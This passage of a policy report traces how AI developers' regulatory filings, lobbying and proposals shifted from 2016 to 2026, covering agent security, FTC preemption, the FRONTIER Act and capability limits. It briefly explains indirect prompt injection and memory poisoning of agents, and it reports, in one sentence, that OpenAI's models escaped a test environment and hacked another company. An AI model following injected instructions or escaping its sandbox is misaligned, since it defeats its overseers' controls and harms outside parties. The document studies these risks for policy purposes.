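Anthropic traced the gap through several NIST documents. A footnote in NIST's draft guide on misuse excludes accidental harm to public safety. A 2024 draft on generative AI listed "misalignment", meaning that a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, but NIST removed it from the final version. Anthropic asked NIST to develop shared terms for these failures, because developers can't compare incidents they describe differently. The request is modest, but it would put misalignment, a form of loss of control, back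 into federal guidance.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that agents have many of the risks of their underlying models and add new ones because of what they can do. BSA (2026) describes security problems and good practices, and encourages research and standards on the open questions.

### How Anthropic would contain an agent

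Anthropic also described attacks on agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them may follow them. In memory poisoning, false information gets into an agent's stored notes, and the agent acts on it long after the original source is gone. Anthropic said it had identified these threats through its own research rather than from observed incidents.

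It argued that no model will resist every attack, so developers and their customers should limit the damage an agent can do if an attack succeeds. They can control the model, the tools it may use, the software that runs it, and the environment it runs in. An agent that is tricked inside a sealed environment with few permissions does much less harm than the same agent with access to a company's passwords.

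Combining controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three controls each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if every attack that gets past the first control also gets past the second, the second adds nothing and one in 100 gets through. Anthropic therefore wanted developers to combine different kinds of controls rather than add more of the same kind.

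Human oversight is one control on AI agents, and Anthropic had data on how people oversee its coding agent. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic concluded that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved". This is reassuring for work that a person can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a database. Anthropic partly addressed this by recommending that agents pause and warn the user before irreversible actions. It acknowledged that such warnings are not fully reliable and that no single company's users are representative.

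Anthropic wanted the government to concentrate on measurement and sharing information instead of "prescriptive technical mandates", though it accepted that regulators might sometimes include measurement in their rules. It reported that CAISI had tested several Claude models before release, under a voluntary agreement, and had tried to defeat their safeguards. This position is compatible with Anthropic's 2023 view that outside red teaming should become a condition of release, because CAISI was asking about the security of agents rather than when a developer may release a model.

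Anthropic's filing does not address liability, although its examples raise the question. If an agent harmed someone without malfunctioning or exceeding its permissions, the injured person would find it hard to prove that the product was defective or that anyone was careless.

CAISI and NIST also asked for comments on how to test models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited responses until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated testing that companies could choose to follow.

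### The FTC's theory of preemption

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement in July and took comments until the end of the month.

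The FTC argued that federal law against deception "impliedly" preempts a state law to the extent that they conflict. A conflict could arise if a state required a company to adjust its hiring software's rankings so that they don't disadvantage one group, while the company advertised the rankings as accurate. If the adjustment misled buyers, federal law would forbid what the state required. The FTC's example was Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado had already replaced in May with a law based mainly on giving people notice.

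NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include xAI, praised the administration's goals in its docket filing but warned that the FTC's policy statement would not protect anyone. It argued that a policy statement is not law, that Congress has not given the FTC express power to preempt, and that courts no longer defer to an agency's view of its own authority. NetChoice also pointed out that when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, it relied on constitutional arguments and did not argue preemption.

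The FTC might therefore call a company's product deceptive if the company followed the state law, but the state could still sue if the company trusted the FTC and ignored that law. NetChoice wanted a safe harbour for companies that comply with state law in good faith, and an FTC report to help Congress write an express preemption law.

The privacy group EPIC also told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC opposed preemption, while NetChoice wanted a version that would survive in court, so their agreement that the legal basis was weak is stronger evidence than either filing alone.

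### Safety refusals and disclosure

NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents more than 1,200 companies, both worried that the FTC might treat safety measures as deception. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a dangerous chemical is withholding accurate information. The Consumer Technology Association gave the more ordinary example of someone asking whether it is possible to mix bleach with ammonia. The literal answer is yes, but a useful answer warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas.

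The FTC had already made an exception for cybersecurity, and both associations wanted to extend it to good-faith efforts to prevent harm. They were right to ask, because a developer shouldn't face a federal investigation for refusing to help a poisoner. The request was also narrow, since it would protect companies only from claims that a refusal was deceptive. It would not excuse a developer whose weak safeguards let the poisoner succeed, and neither association said who should pay in that case.

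NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association both discussed who should tell users about a system's limits. NetChoice said this duty belongs to the company that offers the product to the public, because the laboratory that trained the model may not know the product exists. The Consumer Technology Association would give the duty to whoever is best placed to make the disclosure. The Association's proposal is better because it allows for cases where only the developer knows about a fault. A developer can also require its customers to pass on a warning, so its distance from the public does not fully excuse it from the duty.

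Both associations argued that the First Amendment protects choices about what a model will and won't produce. They used this argument against the FTC, but companies could also use it against a state or federal law that required models to refuse certain requests. Neither filing proposes testing frontier models, and both mention dangerous content mainly as a reason to protect companies that block it.

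### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

By the end of 2026 the most important preemption text was the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The July version was closer to a ceiling on state law than a floor, because it would have stopped states from requiring AI developers to meet new obligations on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor" preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive.

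Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state allowed three days and another allowed 30. The deadline would be 15 days everywhere if the federal law were a ceiling, but if it were a floor, the three-day deadline would stand and the 30-day one would shorten to 15. A national company would then probably report every serious incident within three days, so the strictest state's deadline would in practice apply nationwide.

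A floor is harder to apply when laws differ in more than one way. If a state requires faster reports but from fewer companies, somebody has to decide whether its law is "more protective". Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it was unclear who would decide.

The trade association CCIA led much of the campaign for a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Both figures cover every kind of AI law, as does OpenAI's count of 781 bills.

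CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, rather than lower spending. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

CCIA also opposed state bills in writing. In March it sent comments to a committee in Connecticut, and in May it asked the governor to veto the resulting bill, but the governor signed it. These documents are formal but were not filed in a federal docket.

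The associations changed their methods more than their views. The Consumer Technology Association noted that it had proposed a national framework in 2023, and the Chamber had wanted federal privacy law to override state law that year. By 2026 they were asking Congress to expressly preempt state AI laws, because an executive order and an agency statement could not do so. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act in July, but that does not show that it opposed the bill.

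### Testing agreed outside the dockets

In August 2026 the administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it. On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and other companies met President Trump and agreed to voluntary safety standards, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The standards included independent audits and safeguards against AI systems hacking other systems.

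This was a notable step for Meta, which in 2024 had preferred voluntary commitments over new laws, and for Google, which in its 2025 filing asked for voluntary government tests but not outside audits. But a promise to accept audits is hard to assess without knowing what the auditors can see or what happens when a model fails. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House created a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers, and that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. An industry body would have the necessary expertise, but its members would write the standards for their own models.

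In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the testing framework a "de facto" licensing system. The text was still secret in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters for Google's 2025 proposal that allied countries accept American test results.

The secrecy also limits what the dockets can show. In 2023 anyone could read why OpenAI supported licences and why the Chamber opposed mandatory audits. In 2026 companies agreed to an arrangement that one analyst compared to licensing, but the public could not read its terms or the companies' comments on them.

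### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

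Under Anthropic's 2023 plan, a model above the risk threshold would not have been released until its safeguards were good enough. The draft bill would instead let a developer release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. The requirement that the danger be "imminent" would make a release even harder to stop. A model that could help a small group prepare a biological weapon over two years might pose a severe danger but not an imminent one, and an open model could spread widely before the case was over.

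The draft is stronger than Anthropic's 2025 filing in one respect, because it gives the government a way to stop a release. A court also protects developers from an official who blocks a model for political reasons. The lack of licensing for evaluators is harder to defend. BSA warned in 2023 that companies could shop for a lenient auditor, and a licence that evaluators could lose is one obvious remedy.

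The bill would also override some state laws. In July 2025 Anthropic had opposed blocking states from acting if the federal government failed to, so critics had good reason to examine this provision closely. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A company may circulate a draft partly to find out what others will accept, so the bill is weaker evidence of Anthropic's settled position than a signed filing, though it is better evidence of what Anthropic was privately asking legislators to do.

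### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

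The proposed limits resemble the licence that OpenAI's 2023 filing suggested for models more capable than those already shown to be safe. Both would require a developer to provide evidence before going further. The main difference is that the government would have issued the licence, while the new limits would start as an agreement among laboratories. A developer that fears losing a race has a reason to leave such an agreement, a problem that MIRI and FLI described in 2016.

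OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably set a minimum.

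Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has improved fairly steadily as models have become more capable. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

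Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it much better at hacking or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep adding dangerous skills through reinforcement learning. This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but not to limits in general, which could also depend on tests of particular skills.

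Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic's 2023 plan to register training runs above that size would not have covered them. The FRONTIER Act applies the same threshold to developers instead, so it would cover a company with one very large model but might not cover a new company that reached the frontier with smaller training runs.

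The table separates the docket filings from the other documents.

| Document | Docket filing? | Testing or limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 (Lehane) | Yes, OSTP | Voluntary work with CAISI in return for preemption |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Yes, CAISI | Better measurement; voluntary tests before release |
| NetChoice, July 2026 | Yes, FTC | No proposal |
| Consumer Technology Association, July 2026 | Yes, FTC | No proposal |
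| White House standards, September 2026 | No | Voluntary independent audits |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No | Unlicensed evaluators; a court may block a model |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | No | Agreed limits, with safeguards required to pass them |
| Kaplan, December 2026 | No | Objections to perplexity as the measure |

All three dockets in the table had closed before OpenAI proposed its limits, and none of the four filings contains a similar idea. NIST had already opened another comment period on 24 November, for a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, such as a novice's better chance of planning a biological attack. Uplift tests measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but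 they are slower and more expensive because they usually need human participants. Companies have until 22 February 2027 to comment.

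## What drove the changes

Company filings changed in two ways that need separate explanations. Large developers wrote much more about catastrophic risk in 2024 than in 2016, and they kept doing so. Their support for binding controls rose in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft backed licensing, but fell within a year. More capable models probably explain most of the new attention to risk. The retreat from licensing seems better explained by the prospect of laws that would have bound the companies. The change of government in 2025 then let them ask for more than before.

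That conclusion depends heavily on when positions changed, and few companies filed comments often enough to establish those dates. The table lists six possible causes and what should appear in the filings if each one mattered most.

| Possible cause | What the filings should show |
|---|---|
| More capable models and new evidence of danger | More concern, and more support for controls, as models improve |
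| Products and revenue to protect | Opposition to rules that burden a company's own business, tolerance of rules that burden its rivals |
| New filers | A new mix of views, while older filers repeat themselves |
| Different questions | Topics that come and go with the agency's notice |
| A change of government | Sudden shifts after an election, in the direction the winners favour |
| Approaching law | Support for rules in general, then opposition once a bill has penalties and a date |

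### OpenAI from June 2023 to March 2025

OpenAI changed its position as much as any large developer, and it made enough public statements to date the changes.

| Date | OpenAI's position | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Licences for future models | ChatGPT had been public for six months |
| March 2024 | Voluntary work with the AI Safety Institute; no mention of licences | ChatGPT had passed 100 million weekly users; a California senator had introduced SB 1047 |
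| 21 August 2024 | Against SB 1047, for federal regulation | SB 1047 was close to a final vote |
| 13 March 2025 | Preemption and liability protection for companies that cooperate voluntarily | California's governor had vetoed SB 1047; Trump had won the election; DeepSeek had released R1; ChatGPT had over 400 million users |

Licences had disappeared from OpenAI's filings more than seven months before the election and almost ten months before R1, so neither event can explain the change. ChatGPT's growth came early enough to have contributed. But the product was already very popular when OpenAI proposed licences, so its growth could only have had a gradual effect, by giving the company more to lose.

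SB 1047 could also have contributed, since Scott Wiener introduced it before the open-weights docket closed, though only seven weeks before. The timing alone doesn't show that it did. OpenAI had also replaced most of its board the previous November, after the old board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, so the cause may have been internal.

The letter that OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener in August is better evidence because it deals with the bill directly. OpenAI wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws", and argued that a federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China. OpenAI was therefore already making its two main arguments for preemption before Trump's victory and the release of R1.

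By March 2025, OpenAI was asking for more and offering less in return. In August 2024 it had called Biden's order "landmark" and said that AI needed federal regulation, as telephones and the internet did. Now it wanted an optional federal scheme, with liability protection for companies that joined. Trump's election and DeepSeek's R1 model both came early enough to have caused this change. Their effects are nearly impossible to separate, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and Lehane cited both R1 and Trump's policy in the filing. He considered R1 important mainly as a gauge of the competition, and warned that America's lead was narrowing.

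### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because states were the wrong level of government. Expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is largely in federal agencies, and a state that competed for the few available specialists would spread them more thinly. OpenAI thought states could still deal with problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. This position is consistent with its 2023 licensing proposal, since the licences could have been federal.

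But it doesn't explain why the binding part disappeared. The three congressional bills that OpenAI endorsed by name concerned the AI Safety Institute, computing for researchers, and education. When the White House invited proposals in 2025, OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership, though it could have asked for a federal licence or a federal version of the precautions in SB 1047.

The argument about China deserves more credit. If a licence took six months to obtain, a developer two years ahead of its nearest Chinese rival would still release first, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind. The most capable model would then come from a company outside the licensing system. R1 was evidence that the lead was short. This is a reasonable ground for reconsidering a proposal from 2023, though someone who accepted the argument might still prefer a faster licence to no licence.

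### When a bill has penalties

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety and security protocols, which California's attorney general could have enforced. It would not have required a licence, and in that respect it was weaker than OpenAI's own suggestion to NTIA, under which a developer might have needed permission before creating a model. But NTIA had no power to license anyone, while SB 1047 was weeks from reaching the governor.

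The day after OpenAI's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill. It accepted an "important and appropriate role" for government regulation of AI but called the bill's requirements premature. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one.

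Developers disagreed about the bill. Google and Meta objected to it, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic faced the same prospect of regulation as OpenAI but did not join it in opposing the bill, so that prospect alone was not enough to turn a company against regulation.

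The same split appeared a year later over SB 53, a lighter California law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it and OpenAI opposed it. The governor signed it in September 2025, and in October Lehane repeated OpenAI's request for preemption. New York enacted its own law, the RAISE Act, that December. Anthropic's policy head, Jack Clark, had criticised an earlier version, so Anthropic did not automatically support state bills. The prospect of a law seems to force companies to be specific, and some turn out to want less regulation than their general statements implied.

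### Washington and Brussels in the same year

In June 2023, OpenAI was suggesting licensing to the US government while European legislators were negotiating obligations for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that OpenAI lobbied EU officials that year to weaken parts of the AI Act. OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use.

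The paper that TIME obtained dates from September 2022, the year before the licensing proposal. In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. The strict rules OpenAI supported were the hypothetical ones, though a company can consistently want strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-4.

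In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the US government for voluntary testing and the preemption of state laws. By August, both had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which includes outside evaluators and deadlines for reporting incidents. Their models, revenue and Chinese competitors were the same in both places, so these can't explain the difference. The EU's AI Act was already in force, and signing the code made compliance easier. The United States had no comparable federal law, and the administration was asking which burdens to remove.

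Companies' positions in both years make sense as choices among the options available to them. It is therefore risky to use a company's requests to infer what it would accept. OpenAI and Google, for example, accepted more in Brussels than they had volunteered in Washington.

### One company under two administrations

Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, under Biden, and again in May 2025, under Trump. At the first hearing, he proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. At the second, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous".

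Altman was answering a senator who, according to a machine transcript by Coconote, asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Few witnesses would have praised something described that way. Altman did not reject all testing, and he said that NIST standards could be helpful, though he didn't think the industry needed them. Still, he had asked for licensing two years earlier, and a licence is a form of prior approval.

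The audience had also changed. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, attacked Biden's order in his opening remarks, saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such rules. An executive who repeated the 2023 proposal would have contradicted the chairman. Altman wrote in his prepared testimony, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted by the blogger thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was just trying to represent his business and fit in with the mood, which is fairly normal for a chief executive.

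Other developers moved in the same direction by different amounts. Google took a firmer position on liability for misuse between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic dropped its 2023 request for registration of training runs but kept a conditional request for mandatory testing.

Companies also shifted while Trump remained in office, so a change of party can't be the whole explanation. In September 2026 several companies agreed to independent audits, and in November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on capability. By then the administration had also become more interested in testing. Companies may respond more to what the government seems likely to do next than to which party governs.

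### More capable models

Google's filings fit this explanation best. In 2016, when AlphaGo was the leading example of AI, Google called much discussion of long-term risk speculative. By 2024, after chatbots had become general-purpose products, it was writing about "extreme risks." Anthropic's 2025 request for government testing drew on the company's finding that Claude was getting better at supporting biological weapons development. The proposal for capability limits came four months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

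OpenAI and Microsoft stopped asking for licences while models were improving. The licences were meant for future, more capable models. The companies may have been reassured by evidence such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 added no significant risk of biological attack, but a test of GPT-4 could not show that those future models would be safe.

Developers that took danger seriously also disagreed about the remedy. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, a short review of public statements from 2023 by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all supported independent testing before release, but only OpenAI and Anthropic supported licensing or registration. Meta and Google later gave nearly opposite answers to the same question about open weights, although they had access to much the same public research.

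If research had persuaded companies, one might expect them to cite it, but Tran and colleagues found that business comments contained 83% fewer citations to research articles than to websites. University comments cited research about eight times as often as business comments of the same length. Developers may have relied on internal results they did not want to publish, but in that case outsiders cannot check whether those results justified the policy.

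### Products and rivals

Companies' interests predict their positions on open weights and chip exports quite well, but they predict positions on licensing badly. A licence costs a leading developer money and may delay its products, but it may also keep competitors out. OpenAI's answer on licensing is therefore only weak evidence that interests shaped its position, because they could also have explained the opposite answer.

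As worded, OpenAI's proposal would usually have required the leading company to get a licence before its competitors, which is some evidence that the proposal was not mainly a barrier to them.

Outside specialists were less worried about regulatory barriers to competition than the public debate might suggest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Only three interviews covered companies using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, which was a fairly good forecast, since OpenAI and Microsoft turned to voluntary frameworks shortly afterwards. The researchers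 did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews do not include the companies' side.

The interviewees also said a company might support regulation because it sincerely cares about public safety or wants to look better than an unpopular competitor. It might also want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays little to comply while its rivals have to catch up. That last reason would fit OpenAI's 2024 suggestion that other developers of very expensive models carry out assessments like those in its own Preparedness Framework, but the suggestion doesn't prove the motive, because a company that believed in its framework would make the same suggestion.

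Anthropic's positions are hard to explain by revenue alone. The company also had a growing business to protect, yet it supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium on state laws. Revenue may make a company more cautious about regulation without determining which regulations it opposes.

### New filers and different questions

Anthropic did not exist in 2016, and without its filings the 2023 and 2025 dockets would contain much less developer support for mandatory testing. Some of that change may come from people moving between companies. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who led "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at Google, moved to OpenAI before they co-founded Anthropic. A concern that once appeared in Google's and OpenAI's filings could later appear in Anthropic's without anyone changing their mind.

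The new filers disagreed with one another. Stability AI, which was also founded too late to comment in 2016, opposed licensing. New companies therefore widened the range of opinion, but their arrival doesn't explain why Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all filed in 2016, changed what they said.

The agencies' questions explain much of what the filings leave out. NITRD's 2025 notice asked about burdensome requirements, and companies listed them. But the questions did not determine Google's answers, which moved in roughly the opposite direction. In 2016 the White House asked directly about safety and control, and Google played down the long-term dangers. In 2025 the White House asked about American dominance, and Google proposed government tests for weapons of mass destruction.

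OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, which was not a response to any agency's questions, already made the arguments about China and state laws that OpenAI would make to the White House the following March. The Action Plan notice therefore did not produce those arguments, though it may have encouraged OpenAI to repeat them.

### Private lobbying and campaign money

Dockets contain only what companies are willing to publish. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite two news reports, but one is by Perrigo, who revealed the paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials, so their claim may not be evidence of a wider pattern. Anthropic also privately circulated a draft bill, leaked in 2026, that was weaker than its earlier public plan, although the two were three years apart.

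OpenAI, by contrast, did not hide its opposition to SB 1047. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* notes that OpenAI emailed its opposition letter to the outlet. By then the company's public and private positions had apparently moved closer together, because it had become more openly opposed to binding rules.

Lobbying spending grew quickly. PowerMap (2026), an unsigned website that cites Senate disclosures, puts OpenAI's federal lobbying at $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

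These totals measure effort but give little indication of which policies the companies wanted. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in that quarter, but the amounts don't show which company wanted stricter rules. Spending also rose too late to explain why licences had disappeared from OpenAI's filings by March 2024, though both changes may well have followed from the same decision to take legislation more seriously.

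Campaign money is easier to interpret because the recipients have declared aims. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reports in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started with at least $100 million. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, who gave their own money rather than OpenAI's. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that fights federal efforts to freeze state AI policy, according to OraCore's opinion piece *AI companies should stop pretending midterm spending is neutral*.

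The spending broadly matches the filings. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had asked for federal leadership and fewer state rules, and Anthropic had objected to blocking state rules. Funding a position costs more than filing a comment, so the match is some evidence that by 2025 the companies meant what they filed.

Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered. Interviewees identified agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They identified advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews and companies' control of information about their own systems in nine. The list may have prompted some of these answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy.

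*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles published around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common narratives. Because the sample consists of press coverage from four events, it can't show whether companies used that argument more often than before. Companies and their allies were already making it in the 2016 docket.

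### Why trade associations move less

An association has to take a position that its members can accept. If three of its 100 members train frontier models and decide that licensing would benefit them, the other 97 still gain nothing and may worry that licensing will spread to ordinary software. The association will probably oppose licensing or say nothing about it, even if those three argue for it elsewhere.

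The filings fit this. Microsoft praised after-the-fact regulation in 2018, supported licensing in 2023 and asked for voluntary frameworks in 2024. BSA, of which Microsoft was a member, did not support licensing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has preferred existing law and voluntary guidance throughout. Its 2024 letter on SB 1047 was more polite about regulation in general than its 2016 dismissal of "rogue AI", but it still opposed the bill. Google and Amazon signed the EU's Code within weeks of CCIA Europe complaining about it.

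Compromise among members may not be why associations' positions looked stable, however. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two interviewees in Europe thought that larger companies could have more control over an association's decisions. An association that had always opposed binding rules would also look stable, because it never had any support for them to withdraw. A fairer test would be an association whose members all train frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum is close to that, but it was founded only in 2023 and avoids the most divisive questions in its filings.

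### What companies tell investors

U.S. public companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K. They may face government enforcement, lawsuits or criminal charges if they leave out something important or mislead investors. A company answering a request for comment has no similar duty to be complete.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Most of the rise came after 2022, which fits the release of ChatGPT, but government warnings about misleading AI claims may also have contributed. Companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since having disclosed a risk helps them if investors later sue.

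The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology firms. Reports from those ten averaged 17 sentences on legal risks from AI, such as new regulation and lawsuits, 11 on competition and 8 on harms to society. This suggests these companies were thinking a lot about regulation and competition, although a document written for investors would naturally emphasize both.

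When the large technology firms did discuss harm to society, they often attributed it to other people. Meta warned investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" using AI. It had made much the same point to NTIA about open models, but as an argument for lighter duties. The warning to investors is somewhat more credible because it described the lack of control as a danger to Meta's own business, and misleading investors carries a legal penalty.

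The researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, though companies did mention cyberattacks and fraud, which were counted separately as misuse. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that wrote most about catastrophe, because they were not public companies in those years. It includes Google's parent company, Alphabet, which filed its report for 2024 within about a year of Google telling NTIA about models that might deceive people or copy themselves.

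Alphabet may have been sincere in both documents. A 10-K covers risks to the company, and lawyers may discourage executives from describing a danger if a court could later hold the description against them. But a developer that expected to pay for a catastrophe would have to treat it as a serious business risk. The silence suggests that large technology companies either considered such a catastrophe too unlikely to mention or did not expect to pay for it.
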